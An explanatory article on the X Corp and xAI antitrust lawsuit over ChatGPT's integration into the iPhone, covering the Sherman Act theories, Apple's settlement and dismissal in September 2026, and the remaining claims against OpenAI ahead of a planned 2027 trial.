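# X Corp and xAI's antitrust case against OpenAI after Apple's removal

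## The lawsuit and the antitrust law behind it

*X Corp. v. Apple Inc.* is a federal antitrust lawsuit in Fort Worth, Texas. Elon Musk's companies X Corp and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI on 25 August 2025 over the deal that put OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, inside the iPhone. X Corp runs the social network X (formerly Twitter), and xAI makes the chatbot Grok. The plaintiffs allege that the deal shut out rival chatbots and helped each defendant keep a monopoly. In September 2026 they settled with Apple and dropped it from the case, leaving OpenAI as the only defendant.

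Antitrust law is the American name for competition law. The main federal statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade (Section 1) and monopolizing, attempting to monopolize or conspiring to monopolize (Section 2). Antitrust law does not punish a company for being large or for beating its rivals. An agreement takes at least two parties, but one company can monopolize alone, so losing a defendant may hurt some claims much more than others.

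### The companies

X Corp and xAI already belonged to the same corporate group when they sued. xAI had bought X Corp's parent company in March 2025, for US$33 billion according to BNN Bloomberg's *Apple and OpenAI must face X Corp’s lawsuit for now*. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI's parent in February 2026 and sold shares to the public that June. In *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed shortly before the share sale, SpaceX gave the dates of both acquisitions and told investors that Musk would keep about 82% of the votes. Some early coverage gets the ownership backwards, such as JURIST's *X targets Apple and OpenAI in antitrust lawsuit*, which describes xAI as a subsidiary of X Corp.

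On 6 July 2026 xAI announced that it was now SpaceXAI, as Engadget reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). The same plaintiff therefore appears as "X.AI LLC" in older court papers and as "SpaceXAI LLC" in Law360's September article *SpaceXAI, Apple Must Show Texas Judge Antitrust Deal Terms*.

X Corp and xAI sued Apple and three OpenAI companies (OpenAI, Inc.; OpenAI, LLC; and OpenAI OpCo, LLC). The OpenAI companies have defended the case together.

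The dispute began over rankings in Apple's App Store. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple and OpenAI fail to dismiss Elon Musk’s antitrust lawsuit*, Musk complained earlier in 2025 that Grok was not climbing the rankings and accused Apple and OpenAI of colluding to keep other AI companies from the top spot. Apple replied that the store was "designed to be fair and free of bias". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused Musk of having manipulated X's algorithm to hurt competitors.

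### ChatGPT on the iPhone in August 2025

OpenAI (2024) announced its deal with Apple on 10 June 2024. The integration gave iPhone owners several ways to use ChatGPT without opening its app. These features reached users on 11 December 2024 with iOS 18.2.

The main route to ChatGPT was through Siri, Apple's voice assistant, which could suggest using ChatGPT for certain requests. The user had to agree before any question, document or photo went to OpenAI, and Siri then presented the answer. Users could also reach ChatGPT through Writing Tools, a set of text features that work across apps. Its Compose option let them describe a piece of writing for ChatGPT to draft, or add pictures that ChatGPT generated. Owners of an iPhone 16 could also point the camera at something, such as a complicated diagram in their class notes, and ask ChatGPT to explain it. The same camera feature offered a Google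 search for people who wanted to buy an item they saw.

According to Apple (2024), the integration was optional and did not require a ChatGPT account. For people without an account, OpenAI agreed not to store their requests or train its models on them, and the system hid their IP addresses. OpenAI's usual data policies applied to people who connected an account. At launch the features ran only on the iPhone 15 Pro and 15 Pro Max and the four iPhone 16 models, so many older iPhones had no built-in ChatGPT.

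The complaint concerns the 2024 and 2025 version of the product, which has since changed. OpenAI's *Setting up ChatGPT with Apple Intelligence*, which covers iOS 26 and 27, describes ChatGPT as an extension that users of the newer "Siri AI" switch on and must ask for explicitly.

### The theory of the case

X Corp and xAI allege that Apple and OpenAI are monopolists that worked together to protect each other. They put Apple's share of US smartphones at 65% and OpenAI's share of generative AI chatbots at 80%. They say Apple fears super apps, which combine messages, payments, a chatbot and much else, because people who do everything in one can change phones without losing much. They argue that a strong AI company is the most likely to build such an app, so Apple gains from keeping OpenAI's rivals weak. OpenAI gains, they say, because ChatGPT is the only chatbot built into the iPhone and receives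 a stream of users' questions that rivals need to improve their products and grow. They also allege that Apple used the App Store to help OpenAI against its rivals by pushing Grok down the rankings, delaying approval of its updates and featuring ChatGPT on a list of "Must-Have Apps".

This argument follows *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), which X Corp and xAI invoke. The federal appeals court in Washington held that Microsoft had unlawfully protected its Windows monopoly by closing off the main routes through which Netscape's web browser reached users. Netscape did not sell an operating system, but its browser threatened Windows because programs might one day run on the browser and make the choice of operating system unimportant. In the phone half of their complaint, X Corp and xAI make the same argument with a super app in place of the browser and the iPhone in place of Windows. The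 parallel is looser for OpenAI, which had no phone or similar dominant platform to defend.

The prompts sent through Siri support X Corp and xAI's case less than they appear to. OpenAI committed not to train on requests from people without a ChatGPT account, and Siri used ChatGPT without an account by default. To show that Siri traffic improved ChatGPT, X Corp and xAI would need evidence about how many people connected an account, or about some other benefit from the traffic.

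In their motions, Apple and OpenAI argued that the deal was not exclusive, did not foreclose competition and had not injured the plaintiffs, according to Mealey's *Judge Wants Jurisdiction Briefing In Apple-ChatGPT Integration Antitrust Suit* (2025). "Choosing one partner first is not unlawful," Apple argued, and pointed out that iPhone users could still reach other chatbots through browsers and apps. OpenAI accused Musk of "a campaign of lawfare".

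Musk and xAI lost two other cases against OpenAI in 2026. On 18 May a federal jury rejected Musk's US$150 billion claim that OpenAI and Altman had betrayed the company's charitable mission, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). On 15 June Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco dismissed xAI's trade secrets suit for good because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to hand over confidential information about Grok.

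### Why the case is in Fort Worth

None of the companies has its headquarters in Fort Worth, so on 1 October 2025 the judge, Mark Pittman, ordered the parties to explain what the dispute had to do with his part of Texas. He gave Apple and OpenAI until 9 October to ask for a transfer. Neither did, although OpenAI argued firmly that the case belonged in Northern California. Apple argued that the case had no factual link to Fort Worth but that a transfer would be inappropriate at that stage.

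Pittman kept the case in Fort Worth with visible reluctance. In the *Order* of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas of 16 October 2025, he found "at best minimal connections" to the city. One of the plaintiffs' best points, he wrote, was that Apple sells iPhones there and OpenAI offers ChatGPT nationwide, an argument that would apply to every district in the country. "Venue is not a continental breakfast," he added, quoting one of his earlier rulings. But no defendant had moved for a transfer, and recent decisions of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court above him, had made transfers much harder to justify. He closed by encouraging all the companies to move their headquarters to Fort Worth.

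The order determines which courts' precedents govern the case. Pittman must follow the Supreme Court and the Fifth Circuit. He may find a decision from another appeals court, such as *Microsoft*, persuasive but need not follow it. The order has no bearing on whether the deal broke the law.

### Agreements under Section 1

To win under Section 1, a plaintiff in the Fifth Circuit must prove that the defendants took part in a conspiracy and that the conspiracy harmed competition in a relevant market (*Golden Bridge Technology v. Motorola*, 2008). An ordinary signed contract is enough to count as a conspiracy. Section 1 does not cover a decision that one company makes by itself. A phone maker that picks one chatbot and ignores the rest, with no commitment to anyone, has made no agreement to exclude the others, however much its choice hurts them.

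The relevant market is the group of products that customers treat as reasonable substitutes, within the area where they can shop. A plaintiff has to define it because nobody can measure a loss of competition without knowing who competes.

A complaint must also contain enough facts to make the unlawful agreement plausible, a rule the Supreme Court set in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). The Fifth Circuit applied it in *JSW Steel v. Nucor* in March 2025, when it upheld the dismissal of a steel company's claim that domestic producers had conspired to deny it steel slab. Gibson Dunn's *Texas Antitrust 2025 Year-End Update* (2026) explains that part of the alleged scheme was lobbying, which the law protects, and that the rest (similar credit demands and similar departures from the technical specifications) did not plausibly point to an agreement. X Corp and xAI start from a better position in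 one respect, since Apple and OpenAI announced their deal themselves, and the dispute is over what the deal committed those two companies to.

Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement automatically, above all price fixing between competitors. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. The rule covers nearly all agreements between companies at different levels of trade, such as OpenAI, which supplies a chatbot, and Apple, which builds it into a phone. It also covers exclusive dealing, in which a firm agrees to deal with only one partner. Gibson Dunn sums up the theory as a "system-level tie" between Siri's chatbot functions and ChatGPT. Tying means selling one product on condition that the buyer takes another, and courts sometimes treat it more harshly. Exclusive dealing seems to fit this case better, because the ChatGPT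 feature is free and iPhone owners can leave it switched off.

The Supreme Court described the rule of reason in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018) as a burden that passes back and forth:

1. The plaintiff must show that the agreement substantially harmed competition, and through it consumers, in the relevant market. Direct proof would be higher prices, lower output or worse quality. Indirect proof combines market power with some evidence that the agreement harms competition.
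2. If the plaintiff manages that, the defendant must show a benefit to competition. OpenAI might say that the deal gave iPhone owners a capable chatbot inside Siri, without an account.
3. The plaintiff must then show that a less harmful arrangement could reasonably have achieved the same benefit. X Corp and xAI might answer that Apple could have offered a menu of chatbots from the start.

If the plaintiff fails at the last step, many courts still weigh the harm against the benefit before they decide. Few cases get that far. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), where college athletes did win under the rule of reason, the Supreme Court cited a count by law professors showing that courts had decided 90% of such cases since 1977 at the first step, always against the plaintiff. That base rate applies to any Section 1 claim of this type, whether or not Apple is a defendant.

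### Monopolies under Section 2

The Supreme Court set out the two elements of monopolization in *United States v. Grinnell* (1966). The defendant must have monopoly power in a relevant market, meaning the power to control prices or exclude competition. It must also have gained or kept that power deliberately, by means other than a better product, business skill or luck. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court repeated that holding a monopoly, and even charging monopoly prices, is lawful without anticompetitive conduct. If ChatGPT has 80% of the market because people prefer it, its rivals have no claim under Section 2.

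Attempted monopolization covers a company that does not yet have monopoly power. Under *Spectrum Sports v. McQuillan* (1993), the plaintiff must prove anticompetitive conduct, a specific intent to monopolize and a dangerous probability of success. Courts judge that probability by the relevant market and the defendant's power in it, so evidence of intent, such as aggressive emails, is not enough. The claim is a natural fallback when the defendant's market share may be too small to prove a full monopoly.

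A claim of conspiracy to monopolize again requires a second party. Under *Stewart Glass & Mirror v. U.S. Auto Glass Discount Centers* (2000), the Fifth Circuit requires a specific intent to monopolize, a combination or conspiracy to that end, overt acts that further it, and an effect on a substantial amount of interstate commerce. The plaintiff must prove that the conspirators meant to create or keep a monopoly, but not that anyone already holds monopoly power. Showing that two companies signed a contract and both expected to profit is not enough to prove that intent.

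Private plaintiffs must also prove antitrust injury under both sections. The Clayton Act of 1914 lets a person who has suffered harm to "business or property" sue for treble damages, or three times the proven loss, and lets private parties seek court orders against threatened harm. But since *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977), plaintiffs have had to show that their harm flows from the loss of competition that makes the conduct unlawful, so losing customers to a popular rival does not count. When the suit was filed, JURIST identified this requirement as a significant hurdle for xAI, with some reason, since xAI competes with OpenAI and would have lost some business to it anyway.

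X Corp and xAI also sued under the Texas Free Enterprise and Antitrust Act of 1983, which bans monopolization and agreements in restraint of trade in wording close to the Sherman Act's. The act tells courts to interpret it in harmony with federal decisions on comparable federal statutes, so far as that fits its purpose of promoting competition for the benefit of consumers. In *Caller-Times v. Triad* (1992), the Texas Supreme Court relied on federal cases to work out when a newspaper's low prices amounted to an attempt to monopolize. A Texas claim will usually have the same outcome as a federal claim based on the same facts.

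### The order of 13 November 2025

Apple and OpenAI asked Pittman to dismiss the complaint before the case reached the evidence stage. On 13 November 2025, in an order of a few sentences, he denied both motions "after a thorough review". He found the issues better suited to summary judgment, the later stage at which a judge looks at the evidence and decides whether any real factual dispute is left for a trial. He added that the order "should not be construed as a judgment (or pre-judgment) on the merits".

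The order was a win for Musk, but it is close to worthless as a guide to the strength of the case. A judge who rules on a motion to dismiss assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, so Pittman did not have to decide whether OpenAI has 80% of any market. Many judges also go through a complaint claim by claim at this stage, explaining which market definition survived or which allegation made the agreement plausible. Pittman "didn't explain his decision", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Apple Lose Bid to Toss Musk xAI Suit Over Competition* (2025). He may have thought every claim plausible, or he may have preferred to decide the hard questions once, on a full record. His preference for summary judgment suggests the second explanation, but the order is too short to be sure.

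The judge can revise the order at any time before final judgment, and OpenAI can raise the same objections again with supporting evidence. In *Apple, OpenAI Can't Yet Nix XAI Antitrust Suit, Judge Says*, Varona (2025) read the order as a sign that the case might end without a jury trial.

The order kept every claim alive and let the parties continue discovery, the process of collecting evidence from each other. On 5 January 2026, X Corp and xAI asked the court to compel the production of evidence. Pittman passed the dispute to another judge, who heard it, along with OpenAI's objections, on 21 January, according to a discovery *Order* of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas (2026). The case continued against both defendants until 14 September 2026, when Pittman dismissed the claims against Apple. The claims against OpenAI remained, as Katz (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s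 X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*.

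## How Apple left the case and where the case stands

Apple left the case through a single court filing. OpenAI then tried to find out what Apple had agreed to, but lost that argument by the end of that week.

### The week of 14 September 2026

On 14 September, X Corp and xAI asked the court to dismiss their claims against Apple. They gave no reasons and did not say whether there was a settlement, according to Claims Journal's *Musk’s X Corp and SpaceXAI Resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story. They said they would keep suing OpenAI. Pittman dismissed the claims against Apple the same day.

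OpenAI filed an emergency motion on Tuesday for the details of the settlement, arguing that the terms might undermine the claims X Corp and xAI were still pursuing against it, according to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*. Under the Fort Worth court's local rules, the other side normally gets 21 days to answer a motion. By calling its motion an emergency, OpenAI was asking Pittman not to wait that long.

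By Wednesday, Judge Pittman had responded with an order that, according to Law360, told Musk's companies and Apple to give him a copy of the settlement for in camera review. In such a review, a judge reads a document privately before deciding whether the other side may see it. Pittman had already let Apple out of the case, although AppleInsider's headline, *Musk doesn't get to just walk away from his Apple lawsuit* (2026), suggests that he was keeping it in.

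Pittman then refused OpenAI's request. He found that the settlement was not relevant to the case against OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*. He probably ruled on Thursday 17 September. That date comes from a machine-written news item, DoNews' *美法官驳回OpenAI动议，苹果无需公开与SpaceXAI和解协议* (2026), but it is consistent with AppleInsider's *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI* (2026), which appeared on Friday 18 September.

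This order of events explains why press reports from the same week seem to disagree about whether there was a settlement. On Monday reporters had only the plaintiffs' filing, which left the question open, and the companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment. From Tuesday they also had OpenAI's motion, and then Judge Pittman's order to hand over a copy of the agreement. That order shows that a settlement exists, so the later reports are right and the earlier ones were properly cautious. The terms are still secret. 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), a Chinese-language article that relays Reuters, reports that neither side had disclosed them in late November.

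### How a plaintiff drops one defendant

Rule 41(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure gives a plaintiff three ways to end a lawsuit voluntarily:

- **A notice.** The plaintiff simply files it, and nobody has to agree. This works only until the defendant serves an answer (its formal response to the complaint) or a motion for summary judgment.
- **A stipulation.** This is a written agreement to dismiss, signed by all the parties who have appeared in the case. It needs no order from the judge.
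- **A court order.** The plaintiff asks, and the judge may grant the request "on terms that the court considers proper".

The rule allows a plaintiff to dismiss "an action", which could mean the whole lawsuit. Courts disagree about whether a plaintiff can use it to drop one defendant and keep another. The Fifth Circuit allowed this in *Plains Growers v. Ickes-Braun Glasshouses* (1973), and that decision binds the federal court in Fort Worth. The Sixth Circuit did not allow it in *Philip Carey Manufacturing v. Taylor* (1961). Plaintiffs there must instead use Rule 21, which lets a judge add or drop a party at any time "on just terms".

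X Corp and xAI most likely dropped Apple through a court order under Rule 41(a), though press reports do not name the rule. A notice was almost certainly too late, because Apple had two weeks to answer the complaint after Pittman refused to dismiss it in November 2025, and the companies then spent months exchanging evidence. A stipulation would have needed OpenAI's signature, and OpenAI's behavior the next day suggests it had not signed one. Reuters also wrote that the plaintiffs had "moved" to dismiss, the legal term for asking a judge for an order, but this is weaker evidence because reporters sometimes use the word loosely. If Pittman used Rule 21 instead, the practical result was the same.

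A judge has little reason to refuse such a request when the defendant being dismissed also wants it. In *Elbaor v. Tripath Imaging* (2002), the Fifth Circuit said that courts should freely grant voluntary dismissals unless the other side would suffer plain legal prejudice, and that the prospect of a second lawsuit is not enough. Courts usually worry about a plaintiff who expects to lose and seeks dismissal after the defendant has spent heavily on its defense. Apple had spent a year defending itself, but it had just settled, so it had no reason to object.

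Apple's departure left OpenAI facing the March trial alone, but a defendant has no general right to keep a co-defendant in the case. OpenAI asked to see the settlement, and nothing in the reports suggests that it asked Pittman to bring Apple back.

### With or without prejudice

A plaintiff can sue the same defendant again on the same claim after a dismissal without prejudice, but not after a dismissal with prejudice. "Prejudice" here means harm to the plaintiff's right to sue, not bias.

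The reports do not say whether Apple's dismissal was with or without prejudice, and only Pittman's order can confirm which. If the order does not specify, the dismissal is without prejudice under Rule 41. But companies that settle usually want the dispute finished, so they tend to ask for a dismissal with prejudice.

The difference may matter little to Apple. Federal antitrust law gives private plaintiffs four years to sue for damages, and the ChatGPT integration reached users in December 2024, so on timing alone X Corp and xAI could sue Apple again well into 2028. But a settlement almost always includes a release, a contract term in which the plaintiff gives up its claims. If this one does, Apple can rely on the release regardless of the order's terms.

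The difference could matter more if the case against OpenAI goes to appeal. A party can normally appeal only once the trial court has finished with the whole case. In the Fifth Circuit, a case may not count as finished if the plaintiff has dismissed a defendant without prejudice, since the plaintiff could still revive the claims against that defendant. In *Williams v. Taylor-Seidenbach* (2020), the full court confirmed that the trial judge can solve this problem by entering a separate final judgment on the part of the case that is over. If Apple's dismissal was without prejudice, the side that loses the OpenAI case may have to ask Pittman for such a judgment before it can appeal.

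A dismissal of Apple with prejudice would not protect OpenAI. Under an old common-law rule, a plaintiff who released one wrongdoer could lose its claims against the others. The Supreme Court rejected that rule for antitrust conspiracies in *Zenith Radio v. Hazeltine Research* (1971), holding that a plaintiff who settles with one alleged conspirator gives up its claims against the others only if it meant to. X Corp and xAI announced on the day they dropped Apple that they would continue against OpenAI, so there is little doubt that they meant to keep those claims.

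### Why the dismissal decides nothing about the merits

Apple's dismissal was voluntary, meaning that X Corp and xAI no longer wanted to sue it. Pittman did not have to decide whether Apple had broken the law. He heard no witnesses on that question and made no findings about smartphones, chatbots or the terms of the ChatGPT deal.

The language of the rules can confuse readers because certain dismissals count as an "adjudication on the merits" even though nobody has examined the merits. The Supreme Court explained in *Semtek v. Lockheed Martin* (2001) that the phrase, as Rule 41 uses it, means the opposite of "without prejudice". Such a dismissal bars the plaintiff from bringing the same claim again in the same court, but it is not a finding that the defendant was innocent.

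A dismissal that follows a settlement decides little, as an earlier antitrust case shows. In *Lawlor v. National Screen Service* (1955), a company that leased movie posters to theaters had sued a competitor for monopolizing the business, settled, and accepted a dismissal with prejudice. Several years later it sued again over what had happened since. The Supreme Court let the second suit go ahead. The dismissal had ended the old claim, but the first court had made no findings, so no question of fact had been decided. The dismissal also did not permit the defendant to break antitrust law in the future.

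Apple's exit is neither a ruling that the ChatGPT deal was lawful nor an admission of wrongdoing by Apple, and the rules of evidence limit what either side may tell a jury about a settlement. Pittman also expressly declined to judge the merits when he refused to dismiss the complaint in November 2025. More than a year after X Corp and xAI sued, no judge has publicly addressed whether their theory is right.

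Guessing at motives is also risky. Apple may have paid or offered something else of commercial value, such as better treatment for Grok. X Corp and xAI may have decided that a case against one defendant would be easier for a jury to follow, or that fighting Apple was bad for business, since both companies sell apps through its store. The plaintiffs could have had any of these reasons whether their case was strong or weak.

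### What the relevance ruling reveals about the settlement

OpenAI had to meet a low standard. A party in a federal lawsuit can obtain any unprivileged document that is "relevant to any party's claim or defense" and worth the trouble of producing, even if it would not be admissible at trial. OpenAI was at a disadvantage because it had to argue for the importance of an agreement it had never seen, but Pittman had read the agreement and still found it irrelevant.

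That makes some terms unlikely. The clearest example is a release covering OpenAI, which would have ended the case and which no judge could call irrelevant. An admission by Apple about how the ChatGPT deal worked, such as whether it shut out other chatbots, would also have been central to the dispute. A promise by Apple to help X Corp and xAI at trial probably would have been too. Courts usually let the other side find out about such promises because they can affect how much a jury should trust a witness.

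Changes to the iPhone are harder to rule out. If Apple had promised to build Grok into Siri, OpenAI could argue that rivals were free to compete for the same place, and that X Corp and xAI no longer needed a court order to get it. X Corp and xAI could reply that a promise made in September 2026 has no bearing on whether they were shut out in 2024 and 2025. A judge might agree that the promise is irrelevant, although that would be a fairly narrow view. The ruling makes such a promise less likely but does not exclude it.

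The ruling reveals almost nothing about what Apple paid, if anything. The amount does not help determine whether OpenAI broke the law. It could matter later, because a payment from one defendant can reduce what another owes, but only if X Corp and xAI win damages. Pittman can revise a ruling of this kind at any time before final judgment, so OpenAI could ask again for the terms after a verdict. It could ask sooner if something at trial made them important, for instance if Apple employees appeared as willing witnesses for Musk's companies.

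DoNews goes slightly further than Law360, reporting that Pittman found no material information in the agreement about the pending dispute. If that is accurate, the settlement is probably simple and contains little about ChatGPT. But the DoNews summary is machine-written, so its exact wording is less reliable than Law360's shorter account.

### The case at the end of November 2026

The last confirmed report on the state of the case dates from 26 November 2026. A jury in Fort Worth is due to hear the case in March 2027, with Pittman presiding, according to 凤凰网. The case number is still 4:25-cv-00914-P, but the name has changed to *X Corp and SpaceXAI v. OpenAI*. X Corp. and xAI's *Complaint* (2025) demanded a jury trial. Its opening line described Apple and OpenAI as "two monopolists joining forces", but only OpenAI will now be on trial.

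The March trial date replaced an earlier one. In October 2025, Pittman put the case on his "four-week docket beginning October 19, 2026", as quoted in MLex's *X Corp. suit against Apple over anticompetitive agreements set for Oct 2026* (2025). A judge hears several cases in turn during such a docket, so the parties know roughly when their trial will start but not the exact day. The reports don't give a date or reason for the change. If the October date still stood when Apple settled, OpenAI was about five weeks from trial, which would explain why it treated the settlement as an emergency.

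OpenAI has named Gary Bornstein, who helps run the litigation department at the New York firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore, as its lead trial lawyer. It also has a team from another New York firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz. X Corp and xAI have named John Hughes of Bartlit Beck, a firm that worked on the lawsuit that ended race-conscious admissions at American universities. Bornstein is also lead counsel for Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, in its long fight with Apple over the App Store, which would have made his appointment awkward while Apple was still OpenAI's co-defendant. He will know a good deal about how Apple runs the store, which X Corp and xAI allege Apple used to hold Grok back.

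Summary judgment is the main thing that could stop the trial, and Pittman has said he would rather deal with the issues at that stage. News coverage up to 26 November mentions no motion for summary judgment by either side and no ruling on one. A motion may already be on the docket, though, because reporters often ignore motions until the judge rules on them.

Any such motion is probably due soon. Under the local rules, unless the judge directs otherwise, parties may not file for summary judgment within 90 days of trial, and each party may file only one such motion. For a March trial, the cut-off falls in December 2026. Judges often set their own deadlines, so Pittman's may differ. If he keeps the one-motion limit, OpenAI will have to put all its arguments in a single motion, including the objections to the complaint that he declined to discuss in 2025.

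In another pretrial dispute, OpenAI tried in January 2026 to stop X Corp and xAI from questioning one of its former executives under oath, arguing that he had nothing to do with the Apple deal, according to Law360's *X Corp. et al v. Apple Inc. et al*.

In a separate lawsuit, Apple accuses OpenAI, OpenAI's hardware company io Products and two former Apple employees of taking trade secrets. Judge Edward Davila has set that trial for 19 July 2027, according to Sellers (2026), in *A trial date is set in Apple and OpenAI’s ongoing legal battle*. The Fort Worth jury, which will hear about Apple's partnership with OpenAI, should be finished by then.

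## Which claims ended and which remain against OpenAI

Apple's exit ended two federal claims, in which X Corp and xAI accused Apple alone of monopolizing smartphones and of attempting to monopolize them. Every claim that named OpenAI continues, including those in which OpenAI is accused of acting together with Apple.

### The counts in the complaint

The complaint of 25 August 2025 appears to be the only one in the case. An amended complaint could have added or dropped counts, but Law360's case history, which runs to May 2026, lists none. Hal Ray, the magistrate judge handling the discovery disputes, was still quoting the original in January 2026. X Corp and xAI did not need a new complaint to drop Apple. To add a count against OpenAI now, they would probably need the judge's permission and a good reason for not acting sooner. Such requests are hard to win a few months before trial.

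| Count | Legal claim | Defendants named | Market | Conduct | Status since September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unlawful agreement (Sherman Act, Section 1) | Apple and OpenAI | Smartphones and AI chatbots | The deal to build ChatGPT into the iPhone | Over for Apple; continues against OpenAI |
| 2 | Monopolization (Section 2) | Apple | Smartphones | The deal, plus Apple's running of the App Store | Ended |
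| 3 | Attempted monopolization (Section 2) | Apple | Smartphones | Same as Count 2 | Ended |
| 4 | Monopolization (Section 2) | OpenAI | AI chatbots | The deal | Continues in full |
| Later | Attempted monopolization (Section 2) | OpenAI | AI chatbots | The deal | Continues in full |
| Later | Conspiracy to monopolize (Section 2) | Apple and OpenAI | Smartphones and AI chatbots | The deal, plus any App Store conduct that was part of the same plan | Over for Apple; continues against OpenAI |
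| Later | Texas antitrust claims | Apple and OpenAI | Same as the federal claims | Same as the federal claims | Over for Apple; continue against OpenAI |

Count 1 can go to trial against OpenAI alone, because people who share responsibility for an injury do not all have to be defendants in the same lawsuit. The Supreme Court held this in *Temple v. Synthes* (1990), where a patient sued the maker of a spinal implant in federal court without suing the surgeon or the hospital there. To win on Count 1, X Corp and xAI must still show that Apple agreed to something unlawful.

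X Corp and xAI are unlikely to win on Texas common law claims instead. Unfair competition requires an independently unlawful act, as the Fifth Circuit explained in *Taylor Publishing v. Jostens* (2000), and civil conspiracy also requires an underlying wrong. If the antitrust counts fail, very little would remain to meet either requirement.

The remaining counts all concern the same deal, so a finding that it did not harm competition would probably defeat every one. They differ in what else X Corp and xAI must prove. The conspiracy count requires proof that Apple shared an unlawful purpose. Count 4 does not, but it requires proof that OpenAI has monopoly power in chatbots.

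### What Apple and OpenAI did together, and what each did alone

X Corp and xAI allege that Apple and OpenAI acted together by making the ChatGPT deal, which the plaintiffs call exclusive. Apple replied that the agreement is "expressly not exclusive" and that its plans to work with other chatbots were public, according to MLex's *Apple moves to dismiss X Corp.'s US antitrust claims over OpenAI agreement* (2025). Apple also called the plaintiffs' case "speculation on top of speculation", according to MacRumors' *Apple Files Motion to Dismiss xAI Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Deal* (2025).

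OpenAI argued that X Corp and xAI had contradicted themselves, because their own complaint showed that the deal was not exclusive. MLex's *OpenAI moves to dismiss X Corp.'s US antitrust claims over Apple agreement* (2025) also quotes OpenAI's accusation that they wanted to give a "business grievance a legal patina". The exclusivity argument is more useful to a court because the court can check it against the contract, whereas Musk's motives do not determine whether the deal was lawful.

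It is harder to say who is responsible for leaving Grok out of Siri. If the contract required Apple to keep other chatbots out, Apple and OpenAI excluded Grok together. But if Apple was free to add them, it may have decided on its own not to, or not yet. In January, when Judge Ray refused to make OpenAI hand over its source code, he described the question as "whether Apple unlawfully excluded Grok from its products and conspired with the other defendants". He did not rule on the claims themselves, but his description fairly summarizes OpenAI's position. Apple controls what goes into the iPhone, and OpenAI is responsible for Grok's exclusion only through its agreement with Apple.

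X Corp and xAI attribute much less to OpenAI acting alone. Their main complaint is that OpenAI signed the deal and benefited from it by gaining what Capital Brief summarizes as exclusive access to billions of user prompts and feedback. Receiving prompts from people who choose to use ChatGPT is not unlawful in itself, so it matters only if OpenAI got them through an arrangement that unlawfully shut out its rivals. In OpenAI's first public response, a spokesperson did not address these points and called the suit part of Musk's "ongoing pattern of harassment".

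Apple alone runs the App Store, and the plaintiffs' allegations about it are the ones that Apple's exit affects most.

### The App Store allegations

About two weeks before the suit, Musk wrote on X that Apple was committing an "unequivocal antitrust violation" and promised immediate legal action. OpenAI (2026) later quoted the post in a court brief. Musk claimed that only OpenAI could top the download chart in Apple's App Store. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Apple and OpenAI over alleged anticompetitive practices* (2025) described the store as the first focus of the complaint.

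X Corp and xAI make three accusations about the store, concerning low placement, absence from the "Must-Have Apps" list and slow review of Grok's updates. These involve different parts of Apple's business, so an answer to one may not answer the others. The accusation about the list is based on an observation from 24 August 2025, the day before they sued.

The plaintiffs' case on placement looks weak. X users replied to Musk that DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, had briefly held the top spot earlier in 2025, SiliconANGLE reported. ChatGPT had already been integrated into iPhones by then. Google's Gemini later took first place from ChatGPT thanks to a popular image model, according to heise's *Competition at the top of the charts*. Musk had said it was impossible for these rivals to reach first place. Apple also denied deliberately pushing down rival chatbots or super apps in search results, according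 to Parameter, a small news site. The DeepSeek and Gemini examples make it hard to argue that Apple reserved the top of the chart for OpenAI, though Apple could still have unfairly held back Grok alone.

The "Must-Have Apps" accusation is stronger because Apple's staff choose what goes on its editorial lists. Heise reported that Musk complained that neither X nor Grok appeared there, although both ranked high in the charts, and asked Apple whether it was "playing political games". His complaint suggests that popularity did not decide which apps got on the list. But it also weakens the accusation about placement, because it relies on the two apps' high rankings. The list on a single day is weak evidence of a plan. X Corp and xAI would need to show how the list changed over time, which other chatbots Apple considered for it, and why Apple chose ChatGPT.

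Review delays should be the easiest to check. Apple examines every update before it reaches users and tells developers that it reviews 90% of submissions within 24 hours on average. The dates on which xAI submitted each version of Grok and Apple approved it would show whether Grok waited longer than normal, but not why. An update can take longer because of a technical fault or a content problem, and reviewers have a lot to check in a chatbot that generates images and discusses almost anything.

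Even if X Corp and xAI proved all three accusations, they would still have to connect them to OpenAI, because Apple could favor one app over another for its own commercial reasons, without an agreement with anyone. AppleInsider's *Elon Musk's X corp files to dismiss App Store favoritism case* (2026) treated the September filing as the end of a case about the store. That is reasonable for the claims against Apple, but the allegations may still come up at trial.

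### Whether OpenAI can be liable for Apple's App Store conduct

A company that joins an unlawful conspiracy can be liable for what its partners do to carry it out. In *Continental Ore v. Union Carbide* (1962), the Supreme Court warned against splitting an alleged conspiracy into pieces and judging each one separately. X Corp and xAI can cite that decision to argue that a jury should consider the Siri deal and the App Store together.

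X Corp and xAI first have to show that Apple and OpenAI's agreement to build ChatGPT into the iPhone was part of the same plan as Apple's alleged treatment of Grok in the App Store. Proving that agreement does not prove that the two companies also agreed to hold Grok back. OpenAI can accept responsibility for the contract it signed and still deny any part in how Apple ranked or reviewed other companies' apps.

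The wording of the complaint makes this harder for the plaintiffs in a case against OpenAI alone, though it will not decide the question. They introduced the App Store allegations as "further and separate steps" taken by Apple, and OpenAI will presumably quote the word "separate" to the jury. X Corp and xAI can answer that the steps were separate from the Siri integration but served the same purpose, which is a natural reading of "further".

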